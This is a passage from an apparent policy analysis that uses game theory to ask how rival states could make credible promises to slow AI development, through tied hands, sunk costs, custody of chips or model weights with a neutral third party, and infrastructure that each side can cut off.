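The usual way to solve such a game is to work backward from the last step. With its hands tied, an insincere state receives *V* − *m* if it reneges and zero if it keeps its promise. It keeps the promise when *m* is at least *V*, which is 60. At *m* = 50 it would gain 10 by reneging, and at *m* = 70 it would lose 10. At exactly 60 it has no preference, so negotiators would want *m* to be somewhat higher.

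The rival can make the same calculation, so when a state stakes 60 or more, the rival expects even an insincere government to comply and trusts the promise. Sincere and insincere states therefore both prefer to stake that much, because a trusted and kept promise gives them zero and a conflict would give them −20. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. Both types send the same signal, so the rival learns nothing about which type it faces. The equilibrium also requires the rival to treat a state that stakes nothing as insincere and respond with conflict.

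In a separating equilibrium, a sincere state would take on the cost and an insincere one would refuse, revealing their types. Patell and Guest prove that tying hands cannot produce this separation in the basic game. An insincere state that refuses the penalty faces conflict and loses 20. If it accepts, it can get at least zero by keeping its promise, so it always copies the sincere state. When *m* is only 50, both types sign and the insincere one later reneges.

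With threats, a cost too small to make a bluffer fight can still stop it from bluffing. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a defender that may or may not care enough about a disputed prize to fight for it. In one example, a weakly motivated defender would fight only if backing down cost it at least 1.02, but a cost of about 0.53 is enough to stop it from bluffing. If challengers believed the bluff, 40 percent would leave the defender alone. The prize is worth 0.8 to it, so its average gain across all challengers would be 0.32. The other 60 percent would attack anyway, and the average loss from backing down would also be 0.32, which cancels the gain. At any higher cost, the weak defender does better to make no threat. An insincere state has no equally good alternative to making a promise, because making none brings conflict.

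That changes if an insincere state also loses something by keeping the promise. In a variant of the game, Patell and Guest suppose that such a state loses an amount *r* when it holds back, because it fears what its rival will do in the meantime. For a slowdown, *r* would be its fear of falling behind. If *r* is 30, an insincere state prefers conflict now, with a payoff of −20, to a slowdown it would have to honor. It refuses to sign if reneging is also no better than conflict, which requires *m* to be at least *V* + *c*, or 80. A sincere state still signs, so the types separate.

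In the same variant, a penalty of 60 may be too small even when *r* is small. With *r* = 10 and *m* = 65, an insincere state loses 10 by keeping its promise and only 5 by breaking it, so the penalty has to reach 70. In general, the penalty must be at least *V* + *r*, but it never needs to exceed 80, because above that an insincere state either complies or does not sign.

Reducible costs have the same threshold as tied hands. An insincere state that has handed over a deposit of *m* receives *V* − *m* if it reneges and gets the whole deposit back if it keeps its promise, so a deposit of 60 keeps it from reneging. Unlike with tied hands, the state also loses its deposit if the rival starts a conflict anyway, on top of the cost of the fighting. A government would therefore want to be sure that a deposit would win the rival's trust before handing it over.

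The size of the deposit also depends on how much of it the state can recover. Quek, in the supplement to the work on four signals, considers a state that can recover only a share δ of a reducible cost. Applied to promises of restraint, this means that a state that keeps its word loses (1 − δ)*m* of its deposit *m*, and the deposit deters an insincere state only if δ*m* is at least *V*. If *V* is 60 and the state can recover 80 percent, the deposit must be 75 and a sincere state loses 15. At 75 percent, the deposit must be 80 and the loss is 20, as much as a conflict would cost. If it can recover less than 75 percent, a sincere state would do better to refuse. Spoilage, storage fees and the lost use of an asset all lower δ, so a deposit that looks fully refundable may be partly a sunk cost.

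### Why sinking costs cannot separate the types

A sunk cost does not change a state's incentive to renege when the trigger is reached. An insincere state that has already spent *m* receives 60 − *m* if it reneges and −*m* if it does not, so it reneges however much it has spent. Sinking costs can therefore reassure the rival only by revealing the state's type, which requires a cost that a sincere state is willing to pay and an insincere one is not.

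A sincere state will pay *m* only if that is no worse than conflict, so *m* can be at most *c*, or 20. An insincere state expects to gain *V*, or 60, by reneging, so it will pay unless 60 − *m* is at most −20. Deterring it therefore requires *m* to be at least *V* + *c*, or 80. No value of *m* meets both conditions. The table shows the results for three values of *m*, which each state would compare with the −20 it would get from conflict.

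| Sunk cost | Sincere state pays and keeps its promise | Insincere state pays and reneges | Who is willing to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −15 | 45 | Both |
| 50 | −50 | 10 | Only the insincere state |
| 90 | −90 | −30 | Neither |

In the middle row, where the cost is between 20 and 80, only an insincere state would pay for the rival's trust, so a rival that understood the game should treat the payment as a sign of insincerity. Sunk costs can work for threats because a resolved state has more to gain from being believed than an unresolved one. In this game the insincere state has more to gain, since the rival's trust is worth 80 to it and only 20 to a sincere state. Adding the fear of falling behind, *r*, does not help, because it gives an insincere state even more reason to renege once it has paid.

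Installment costs fail for the same reason. They would have to exceed 80 to deter an insincere state but stay below 20 to avoid deterring a sincere one. If a state can stop paying once it reneges, installments also give it more reason to renege. Suppose a government still owes 10 for inspections when the trigger fires. Reneging would then save it 10 on top of the 60 it gains, so any separate penalty would have to rise to 70.

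### If a sincere state values the agreement itself

Patell and Guest's result on sunk costs depends on the assumption, which may be too pessimistic, that a sincere state gains nothing from a kept promise beyond avoiding conflict. A government that fears losing control of AI would presumably value the slowdown itself. We can extend their model by supposing that a sincere state gains *b* from a kept agreement and an insincere state does not.

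A sincere state is now willing to sink up to *b* + *c*, while an insincere state will still sink no more than *V* + *c*. A sunk cost can therefore separate the two only if *b* exceeds *V*. With *b* = 70, a sincere state would pay up to 90 and an insincere one no more than 80, so a sunk cost of 85 would tell them apart. With *b* = 50, a sincere state would pay no more than 70, so no sunk cost would tell them apart.

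*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In a two-round version of the model, a benign state prefers cooperating with a cooperative partner to exploiting it, and a hostile state prefers the reverse. If the first-round stakes are too low, hostile states also cooperate so that they can cheat later, and if the stakes are too high, benign states are afraid to cooperate. Some level in between always separates the two types, however little the states trust each other at the start. Cooperating in the first round works as a signal because a hostile state loses more than a benign one by giving up the chance to exploit the other side. A sunk payment costs both types the same, so it must meet the stricter condition that *b* exceeds *V*.

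People are harder to reassure than the model implies. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, had people play Kydd's game in a laboratory. As the model predicts, benign players identified one another best at intermediate stakes. But they cooperated much less often than predicted, and low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder, although in theory it should not. A government that sank 85 might therefore still fail to convince its rival.

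There are good reasons to expect *b* to be above zero. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extended a game of the AI race to include cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment, and found that these could create conditions for cooperation. It is less clear whether *b* exceeds *V*. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) modeled a pause in AI development agreed between a leading country and a follower. In its main example, each country values a kept agreement at 1.5 units more than an open race, with 0.9 coming from lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from savings on development. A successful breakout is worth 2.2 units more than the race, so both countries gain a good deal from the agreement but would still break it if nobody were watching. Sunk costs could not separate a state that valued the agreement at 1.5 from one that valued a breakout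 at 2.2.

An insincere state may share some of the benefit of a kept agreement, since a catastrophe would hurt it too, and a smaller penalty is then enough to tie its hands. If such a state gains 20 from a kept agreement, reneging improves its position by only 40, so a penalty of 40 is enough.

### If a breach might go unpunished

The calculations so far assume that every breach is penalized, but a state that cheats in secret may expect to escape the penalty. A second extension of the model therefore adds *q*, the probability that someone both catches and punishes a breach. Reneging is now worth *V* − *qm* on average, so the penalty *m* must be at least *V*/*q*. That is 120 at *q* = 0.5 and 240 at *q* = 0.25. A state with only 100 to stake needs *q* to be at least 0.6, and a penalty of 50 is too small even if every breach is caught and punished.

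A breach brings the penalty only if it is both detected and punished. If inspectors have a two-thirds chance of noticing a breach, and a noticed breach has a three-quarters chance of bringing the penalty, *q* is one half. Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection may not deter a violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. The consequences he considered were world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, and military measures that would restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, or go further. Greater transparency could raise the chance of detection, but would not by itself make anyone act on a detected breach.

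A fairly modest chance of detection can be enough to deter a breakout when the consequences are severe. In Gan's example, the other country restarts its own program if it detects one. A successful breakout is worth 0.7 more than cooperation, but getting caught leads to an open race, which is worth 2.2 less than a successful breakout. The required chance of detection is 0.7 divided by 2.2, or about 32 percent. Gan points out that at this level, 68 percent of any breakouts that did occur would still succeed. The agreement would depend on governments estimating their own odds correctly, and a government that overrated its ability to hide would probably get away with cheating.

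Gan's example also shows why *q* may fall over time. Computing capacity keeps growing during a pause, so a secret program started later reaches the leader's frozen position sooner. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years in, which leaves less time for detection. Monitoring that would detect 32 percent of breakouts at the start would detect about 17 percent by then, and a fixed penalty would have to nearly double to compensate. More intensive monitoring could restore *q*, but neither country will pay more for it than it gains from cooperating. The necessary monitoring becomes too expensive after month 18.9. At half the cost, it stays affordable through month 31.8, after which a secret program could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended.

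The punisher must also want to carry out the punishment. A country that responds to a breakout by racing takes on the dangers of the race. In the scenario Gan uses as the basis for the physical side of the model, a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If governments saw the risk that way, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond, and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research during the pause. A penalty that does little harm to the punisher, such as withholding an asset, avoids this problem.

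In the basic game, a sincere state never suffers the penalty, so it should not mind how large *m* is. In practice, an inspector might make a mistake or a rival might fake the evidence, and Patell and Guest expect a state to want more certainty about the evidence as the penalty grows. Suppose that a state which has kept its promise still has a probability *f* of suffering the penalty. Complying then no longer guarantees safety, which weakens deterrence and raises the required penalty to *V*/(*q* − *f*). With *q* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, the required penalty is 150, and a sincere state expects to lose 15 through error, which is still better than a conflict. If *f* doubles to 0.2, the required penalty is 200 and the expected loss is 40. A sincere state would then refuse to sign, so accurate evidence is as important as a high chance of detection.

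### If the government changes before the trigger

Everything above assumes that a state's type stays fixed. To show how the type shift problem could undermine a signal, Patell and Guest let *p* be the probability that a restrained state turns aggressive before the final step. The rival loses *L* with probability *p* if it trusts the promise, and loses *c* for certain if it chooses conflict. It trusts only if *pL* is at most *c*, so *p* can be at most *c*/*L*, or 0.2. If a sincere government had a 5 percent chance each year of giving way to an insincere one, the cumulative probability would pass 0.2 after a little more than four years, so a trigger expected within two years would leave some margin.

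The calculation assumes that a state that turns insincere will renege. But the pooling equilibrium it is supposed to upset exists only when *m* is at least *V*, and then an insincere state keeps its promise too. A change of government therefore matters only if the new government would gain more from reneging than the old estimate of *V*. With a penalty of 60, a successor that would gain 60 complies, but one that would gain 90 reneges. The limit of 0.2 applies to the chance of getting the second kind of government. Raising the penalty to 90 would make that government comply too.

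Sunk costs offer no such protection. Even where *b* exceeds *V* and a payment of 85 proves that today's government is sincere, the limit of 0.2 applies to any change from a sincere government to an insincere one, however little the new government would gain from reneging.

The rival may also doubt that the present government is sincere. If the penalty is too small to hold an insincere state, the two doubts add up. A 10 percent chance that the present government is insincere and a 15 percent chance that a sincere one will change give a total risk of 23.5 percent (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15), which is more than the rival would accept, although it would accept either risk alone.

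Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, classifies a partner in an arms control treaty as a complier, a violator or a "deterrable", which complies only because it might be caught. In these terms, raising *m* turns violators into deterrables. The rival does not need every possible government to keep the commitment, only enough of them to bring the chance of reneging down to 20 percent.

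This gives a practical way to choose *m* when nobody knows what *V* will be. Suppose the rival thinks reneging has a 50 percent chance of being worth 40, a 35 percent chance of being worth 60, and a 15 percent chance of being worth 150. A penalty of 60 leaves a 15 percent chance of reneging, which the rival will accept. If the chance of the highest value rises from 15 to 25 percent, a penalty of 60 is no longer enough, and it must increase to 150. The power shift problem could therefore appear suddenly, because a modest change in what governments expect from powerful AI might more than double the stake they demand from each other. If a deposit worth 90 at signing lost half its value before the trigger fired, it would no longer deter a government that stood to gain 60.

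The 20 percent limit would be higher, and the rival easier to reassure, if the rival had less to lose from being cheated or more to lose from a race. If it could detect a breach early and resume its own development, *L* might be 50 instead of 100, and it could accept a 40 percent chance of reneging. With *L* still at 100, a rival that valued the slowdown and gained 20 from a kept agreement would accept a chance of up to one third, because refusing would mean giving up that gain as well as suffering the conflict.

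### If both states have promised

In Patell and Guest's game, only one state makes a promise. Another extension shows how much larger the penalty must be when both states promise and each fears that the other will renege. Let *x* be the chance that the other side reneges, and suppose that the same numbers apply to both states. Suppose also that if both renege, they end up in a conflict and each still incurs its penalty.

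A state that keeps its promise loses *L* if the other side cheats. If it cheats first, it loses only *c*, which saves it *L* − *c*, or 80. The penalty must now be at least (1 − *x*)*V* + *x*(*L* − *c*). For an insincere state, the minimum rises from 60 to 62 when *x* is 10 percent, and to 70 when *x* is 50 percent.

The effect on a sincere state is proportionally larger. A sincere state gains nothing from exploiting its rival, so it would need no penalty to keep the agreement if it trusted the rival to do the same. But with a 50 percent chance that the rival will cheat, it would renege out of fear unless it faced a penalty of at least 40. Two sincere governments could both break the agreement if they distrusted each other enough.

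With these numbers, a penalty of 80 on each side would make keeping the promise the better choice whatever the other state did. That is a third more than the 60 needed when only one state has promised. Both figures assume that every breach brings the penalty. If only half of breaches did (*q* = 0.5), the 80 would rise to 160. A real agreement would probably release a state from its penalty once its rival had cheated, but the state would first have to discover the cheating and convince whoever controlled the penalty that it had happened.

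## Placing compute or model weights with a third party

In a custody arrangement, a state hands an asset to a third party and forfeits the asset if it breaks the agreement. Patell and Guest call this escrow and consider it among the more promising ways to back a promise of restraint, because negotiators can in principle make the deposit as large as they need. They still consider the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to give up that much sovereignty today.

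### How custody would work

The parties first choose an asset that its owner would hate to lose. Money is the simplest, but the owner of AI chips can keep using them remotely while they sit in a country it does not control. Chips for training models suit this best. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that training depends far less on location than answering users' queries, which works better close to the users. Inspectors would want access to training chips anyway, because a slowdown would limit training.

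Choosing the custodian is harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a report on enforcement built into chips, describes it as extremely difficult to find or create a body that all major powers would trust to inspect and enforce. The parties might instead divide the job, with one country providing the site, a company from another running the machines, and a panel ruling on breaches.

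Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call a site of this kind a neutral data center. A third state or an international institution controls it, both parties verify and monitor the equipment, and in normal operation nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. Its main purpose is to check compliance, but Harack and colleagues point out that it would also work as a commitment device. A state with some of its compute there could not leave the agreement and keep all its compute.

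Chips moved abroad may still be within their owner's reach. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 data center projects outside the United States. They found that, by value, American companies operate 48 percent of all the projects and 56 percent of those with reported AI uses. The American government can claim legal authority over those companies wherever they work. If one of them ran the custody site, Washington might order it to resist a forfeiture, and Beijing would therefore find the deposit less credible. An operator from neither country would be more convincing.

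Remote use exposes the owner's secrets to whoever controls the building. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a partial remedy, the hardware enclave, a protected area inside a processor. Keys fused into the chip encrypt data as it leaves the processor, and a remote user can check that the enclave is genuine and running the expected code before relying on it. But Harack and colleagues warn that a state with physical access to the machines might still extract data. They think the main technical barrier to building a neutral data center is security problems that have no publicly known robust solution.

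The agreement must also define a breach. Training a model above the agreed size is the obvious case, but refusing an inspection or removing chips without permission should also count, because a state that cheats in secret will try to keep anyone from proving it. Patell and Guest offer the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent for deciding when to impose a penalty. Any participant could notify the UN Security Council of significant non-performance, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to continue the relief. A custodian could similarly shut off the chips a fixed number of days after a complaint unless the panel rejected the complaint. That would make a deserved penalty harder to block, but it would also make it more likely that a compliant state is penalized by mistake.

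Once a breach is established, the custodian can disable, seize or destroy the chips. Disabling them is the easiest to reverse and may only require cutting the power. Seizing them gives whoever receives them a reason to allege a breach. Destroying them leaves the owner nothing to retake, but makes an error permanent. It would be sensible to cut the power first and destroy the chips only if the panel confirms the breach or the owner tries to retake them.

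Harack and colleagues add that each party might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers on its own if an attack on the site threatened its secrets. Wiping the data would leave a deposit of chips intact, but a right to destroy the hardware would let either party impose the penalty on the other at any time, even if there had been no breach.

### Returning the deposit, and keeping it from its owner

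If the custodian returns the deposit on a fixed date, or when AI reaches an agreed level, a state could wait to get its chips back and then renege. Patell and Guest suggest two solutions. The state could leave the deposit in place indefinitely, which is easier to accept if it can still use the chips. Or the custodian could return the deposit long after the state reaches the agreed level, which would give rivals a period of relative safety to negotiate or catch up.

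The problem is smaller for a slowdown that has an end date. Patell and Guest have in mind a promise never to exploit an advantage, which a state could break at any time. A state that has promised a two-year slowdown has met its obligations after two years and can then have its chips back. The custodian must not return them when the trigger fires, because that is when the deposit begins to matter. The custodian could also return them in stages. For example, if progress on safety and monitoring had cut the gain from reneging from 90 to 45, the custodian could return half of a 90-unit deposit.

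An owner might instead take its chips back by force. Patell and Guest worry that a state with powerful AI could attack the custodian with the same military capabilities it was using against its rival. They answer this in part by suggesting that the custodian could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed the attack on the rival, so the state would have to strike both at once. With an early trigger, the state would probably not yet have overwhelming military superiority. It would also have to attack a neutral country and bring delicate equipment home in working order.

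That answer works less well against secret cheating. The custodian would not see a forbidden training job that a state ran at home, and the state could meanwhile withdraw its deposit a few racks at a time by claiming they needed repairs. Brookings notes that standalone chips such as Nvidia's H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while some larger designs are much harder to steal. Requiring both parties to consent to every removal would help, provided that inspectors also check that chips sent out for repair come back.

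### A deposit that loses its force

The size of the deposit is a harder problem. Patell and Guest observe that a deposit large enough to deter an aggressive government may be politically impossible, and the power shift problem makes this more likely.

Chips also become obsolete as newer ones are released. Suppose a state would gain 60 by reneging and deposits chips worth 60, which just meets the condition that *m* be at least *V*. Suppose also, for illustration, that chips lose half their value every two years. After *t* years the deposit is worth 60 × 2^(−*t*/2), or 30 if the trigger fires two years after signing. If the gain from reneging has meanwhile grown to 90, the state comes out 60 ahead by breaking its promise.

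The table shows what it would take to keep up with the gain by adding chips once a year.

| | At signing | After one year | After two years (trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from reneging | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Original deposit if nobody adds to it | 60 | 42 | 30 |
| New chips needed to match the gain | 0 | 33 | 37 |

The state would have to deposit about 130 in total, more than twice the original amount. The added chips also lose value, so the second top-up is larger than the first.

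The last top-up in this schedule falls due just as the state is deciding whether to renege. If the state withholds the top-up, it forfeits chips that are by then worth 53 and gains 90. The top-up is therefore also a deferred promise, with the same weakness as the promise it is supposed to support.

The parties could avoid this by requiring the top-up earlier. Chips worth 127 after one year will still be worth 90 after two, so the state would add 85 at the one-year mark and nothing at the trigger. It would deposit 145 in total, compared with 180 if it deposited everything at signing. If it refused the top-up, its rival would find out a year before the slowdown was due to begin, while still free to develop AI at full speed.

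Payments would also have to continue during the slowdown, because a deposit of 90 loses about 26 in the following year, even if the temptation to renege stops growing. An uncertain trigger date adds to the difficulty, because a deposit of 180 made at signing would shrink to 64 if the trigger took three years to fire instead of two.

Governments might accept such sums more readily as part of their normal expansion. Harack and colleagues suggest that states gradually increase, in lockstep, the amount of compute they keep in neutral territory. The deposit could, for example, be a fixed share of each state's total. At a 40 percent share, a state that owns chips worth 100 would deposit 40, and if it bought another 100 it would deposit another 40.

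Setting a deposit as a share of a state's compute requires a reliable count of its chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have governments locate and monitor every set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a register of who owns each chip and where it is. A state that hid chips from such a register would deposit less and have more compute available for a breakout.

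A state that forfeits chips may lose more than their market price. Once AI does much of the research, compute determines how many AI researchers a state can run, so losing chips would slow a breakout when speed mattered most. If forfeiting the chips would cut the gain from reneging from 90 to 30, the penalty is 60, even if the chips would sell for only 30. The size of this effect depends on how much compute the state has left at home. This is an important advantage over cash, because losing cash would do less to slow a breakout if the state had already stockpiled the chips it needed.

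Patell and Guest also suggest depositing something that powerful AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. But a rival would struggle to judge whether a government on the verge of technological dominance would give up that dominance to save them.

### Why copies defeat a deposit of weights

Model weights are a weaker deposit than chips, despite their value. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that an adversary that steals weights can replicate a model's capabilities without doing the underlying research. But the owner can keep running a model from any copy of the weights it has at home, whereas it can no longer use chips held abroad once a custodian cuts them off. Depositing weights therefore withholds nothing unless someone has accounted for every other copy. Inspectors can count chips, but they have no comparable way to rule out another copy of the weights.

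A deposited copy could serve as a different kind of hostage if the custodian promised to release it to the rival after a breach. The owner would keep its model but lose some of its lead, however many copies it had made. This arrangement would give the rival a strong motive to fabricate a breach, and a release would spread a powerful model just as the slowdown was collapsing. The threat would also weaken as the model aged, because a state that had secretly trained a better model would care much less about losing exclusive use of the old one.

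Splitting an encryption key solves the narrower problem that a single custodian might use or leak the weights. Cryptographers can divide a key into nine shares so that any six holders can rebuild it together, while five learn nothing useful. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes something similar for a joint project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work. The project would encrypt its model weights and distribute the parts among the founding members. Two thirds of them, or six of the nine it suggests, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. The aim is to prevent the United States from taking sole control of the project once it succeeds.

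Split keys stop protecting the weights once the holders unlock them to run the model, unless the machines prevent copying. They also don't protect against copies made before encryption, so they suit a new model trained under shared control from the start, as in Forethought's plan, better than one a state already has. Two rivals could apply the idea to their next generation of models by training them in a neutral data center and never letting the weights leave. A state that reneged would then lose its best model along with the chips, unless it had smuggled out a backup.

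*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes another way to keep any one party from holding a whole model, called model splitting, in which each party holds a different part of the model's parameters. A split model's value as a deposit would depend on how much compute a state needs to rebuild the rest from its own part. Relatively little research exists on the method. The paper also discusses cryptographic techniques that would let several parties share control over a model's use.

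*AI Security Priorities* proposes the secure weight module, a purpose-built device with a minimal interface that would hold the weights. Even the most advanced protected systems today rely on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromises any one of them can expose the weights. A working module could make custody of weights meaningful, but only for models that had never existed outside one.

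Even if the weights could not be copied, the owner could train a replacement. Losing the deposit would therefore set the owner back by no more than the time and compute needed to retrain. Both would probably fall as AI took over more of the research, so a deposit of weights, like a deposit of chips, could become a much weaker commitment before the trigger.

### What the host wants and what it risks

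Several governments are already competing to host AI data centers. According to Brookings, some offer abundant energy, streamlined permits and large subsidies. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centers there. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* attributes the Gulf states' early role to geopolitical urgency, state money to invest, centralized government and commercial appeal to American firms.

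Brookings warns that if much of America's AI industry comes to depend on foreign sites, the host countries may gain leverage over American decisions, which they could use in a diplomatic dispute. A custody agreement would create such leverage deliberately and limit its use to enforcing an AI agreement. A commercial data center in the Gulf does not yet serve that purpose, because the host could shut it down over an unrelated dispute and has no duty to shut it down if Washington breaks a promise to Beijing. The data center would become a hostage to an AI agreement only if the owner, the host and the rival all accepted the terms of forfeiture.

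A host would also face physical danger. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East in response to the US military's Operation Epic Fury. Amazon confirmed structural damage and interrupted power, and fire suppression systems caused further water damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Brookings lists defenses such as reinforced buildings, underground sites and anti-drone jamming, but considers them expensive and possibly unreliable against sustained swarms of cheap drones.

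An attack of this kind could upset a custody agreement even if neither party was involved. Suppose an outsider destroys a deposit of 60 while its owner is keeping its promise. The owner has suffered the full penalty for reneging without having reneged, and until someone replaces the chips, it has no deposit left to lose if it does. The parties could agree to share the cost of replacement, but large training clusters are slow to rebuild. Brookings' point that no agreement with a host can guarantee the hardware's safety is especially important here, because the agreement relies on the risk of losing the hardware to deter the owner from reneging.

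The host also has to be willing to penalize a breach. A country that earns rent from a data center and fears retaliation from the powerful state that owns the chips may prefer to overlook one. If the owner thinks there is only a three-in-four chance that the host will carry out the penalty, it takes a deposit of 80 to deter a breach that would gain the owner 60. Guaranteeing the host's income after a forfeiture would remove its financial reason to hesitate, but not its fear of retaliation.

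Using several hosts would make the deposit safer. Harack and colleagues recommend a set of neutral facilities in different countries so that no single host can extract concessions by threatening a shutdown. If a state divided a deposit of 90 equally among three countries, each could threaten only 30, and the owner would have to raid all three to recover everything. If each host had an independent three-in-four chance of acting, the owner's chance of losing nothing would fall from 25 percent with one host to under 2 percent with three. The average loss would be the same, so splitting a deposit that was too small would not make it sufficient.

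### What Russia's frozen reserves did and did not deter

A state that leaves valuable assets within its adversaries' reach can lose access to them, as Russia's central bank did with its reserves. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, foreign governments froze about €260 billion of Russian assets, of which about €190 billion sits at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium (Meduza, *Euroclear rejects Moscow ruling seeking massive damages, keeps Russian assets frozen*, 2026). Ferrari Minesso, Krahnke and colleagues built a database of such measures going back to 1914 and found few freezes on this scale (*Seizing central bank assets?*, 2025).

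The prospect of losing the reserves did not prevent the invasion. Russia had never agreed to forfeit them, and its leaders apparently did not expect to lose them. In March 2022, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told students in Moscow that nobody predicting Western sanctions "could have pictured" the freeze, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russian senior official admits Western sanctions caught country off guard*. Lavrov had reasons to portray the freeze as outrageous, but his remark fits the model. A government that puts the chance of losing €260 billion at 5 percent will weigh it as a loss of €13 billion. Nobody could have missed the invasion, so almost all the uncertainty was about whether anyone would impose the penalty.

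Russia's reserves therefore provide little evidence about whether a deposit with agreed terms would deter a breach. They do show that merely holding assets abroad may not deter one, so American data centers in the Gulf may not already restrain Washington. Russia's leaders may also have valued the war more than the money, in which case they would have invaded even if they had been certain of the freeze.

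The freeze did not make Russia withdraw either. Perrotta Berlin (2026), in *Sanctions Against Russia*, concludes that the sanctions as a whole failed to deter Russia but did limit its revenues, access to advanced technology and financial flexibility. Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024), in *The Economics of Sanctions*, call their economic impact mixed, with only a moderate contraction in official figures. Neither finding isolates the effect of freezing the reserves. Once a penalty is in force, it gives a state a reason to stop only if stopping would get the asset back. A custodian could offer to restore a state's chips in return for compliance if it had disabled them, but not if it had destroyed them.

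Freezing Russia's central bank reserves was much easier than deciding what to do with them. In *Legal: The Freezing of the Russian Central Bank's Assets*, Moiseienko (2023) calls the international coordination unparalleled in its speed, but identifies state immunity, which protects a government's property from foreign authorities, as the key legal question. Since 2024, income from the frozen assets has helped fund aid to Ukraine. Seizure of the assets themselves was still under discussion in August 2026, when EU foreign ministers revived the idea in a letter (Blackburn 2026, *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure*). An AI custody agreement could avoid part of this delay if each state waived immunity for its deposit when it signed.

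The letter also acknowledged that no member state should bear undue financial risk, and Euroclear's experience shows why. In May 2026, a Moscow court ordered it to pay the Russian central bank about 18.2 trillion rubles, more than the assets it holds. In its *Update on Russian sanctioned assets May 2026* (2026), Euroclear rejects the court's jurisdiction and says its finances are unaffected. It sued in Belgium in June to block enforcement, as Landauro reported in *Euroclear sues Russian central bank over €220 billion damages claim*. In July it lost its appeal in Moscow, according to Reuters' *Moscow court rejects Euroclear appeal in frozen assets case, state media reports*. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that lawyers had earlier warned that Russia could pursue Euroclear's assets in countries such as China, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. A country or company holding American or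 Chinese chips would face an even more powerful claimant, and would probably want both governments to promise in advance to cover its losses. The government that had just forfeited its chips might not honor that promise, so the custodian would have to hold the money from the start.

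## Building infrastructure that each side can cut off

Two rival states could enforce a slowdown without a custodian if each depended on something the other could withdraw. For example, Chinese developers might train their models on rented American computers, while American data centers ran on electrical equipment that only Chinese companies could repair. If either government reneged on the slowdown, the other could cut off its service without waiting for a court or a neutral host.

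Infrastructure that each side can cut off ties both states' hands only if each depends heavily on the other. If China would lose 100 from a cut-off and the United States would lose 10, and either could gain 60 by reneging, the threat of a cut-off would hold a Chinese government to its promise but give Beijing no reason to trust an American promise.

### What makes a good hostage

Ancient enemies dealt with the same problem by giving each other hostages and drinking wine from the same glass, as Schelling (1980) recalled in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Neither drinker could poison the wine without poisoning himself. Two states could copy either custom by exchanging services that each can withdraw or by sharing a facility that neither can run alone.

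Schelling also explained why a penalty that passes through an outsider may fail. Suppose a house buyer bets a friend that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the friend a small sum to cancel the bet, so the commitment holds only if the friend is hard to reach or has no reason to give way. A state could put similar pressure on a custodian holding its chips. Mutual dependence removes the outsider, but a state that reneged could still offer its rival a concession to keep the service running.

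Companies face a commercial version of this problem when they make specialized investments, such as a factory that can supply only one customer. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguished between using such investments to make credible commitments, which are reciprocal and protect the relationship, and using them to make credible threats, which one side makes alone to gain an advantage. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, argued that businesses govern their contracts mainly through private arrangements rather than through the courts. Washington and Beijing would have to do the same, because no court could make either of them slow down.

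Ideally, a hostage is valuable to the giver and almost useless to the holder. Williamson imagined a king who must send a rival one of his two daughters, whom he loves equally. He should send the plainer one, because the rival will be less tempted to keep her. AI chips make poor hostages because whoever holds them can use them. Repair services work better because a supplier that recalls its engineers does not acquire its customer's factory.

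A hostage that the holder can use does have the advantage of compensating the victim of a breach. In the earlier example, a rival that would lose 100 if cheated accepts at most a 20 percent chance of being cheated. If the rival could seize assets worth 30 to it, its loss would fall to 70 and it could accept a chance of about 29 percent. But the rival could then also gain by inventing a breach.

In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman describes how King Stephen of England took William, the second son of John Marshall, as a guarantee that John would surrender a castle. John instead used the delay to bring in supplies and hire troops. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son, and the hammer and anvil to forge more. Stephen had overestimated how much John valued William. He was also too soft-hearted to carry out the threat, so taking a son John loved more might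 not have helped.

### When a cut-off would deter a breach

A supplier must be willing to cut its rival off after a breach but not before one. Suppose that ending the service costs the supplier 10 in lost sales. The supplier will keep the service running if slowing down a rival that is keeping its promise is worth only 5, but will end it if slowing down a rival in the middle of a breakout is worth 40. The rival therefore stands to lose the service if it reneges.

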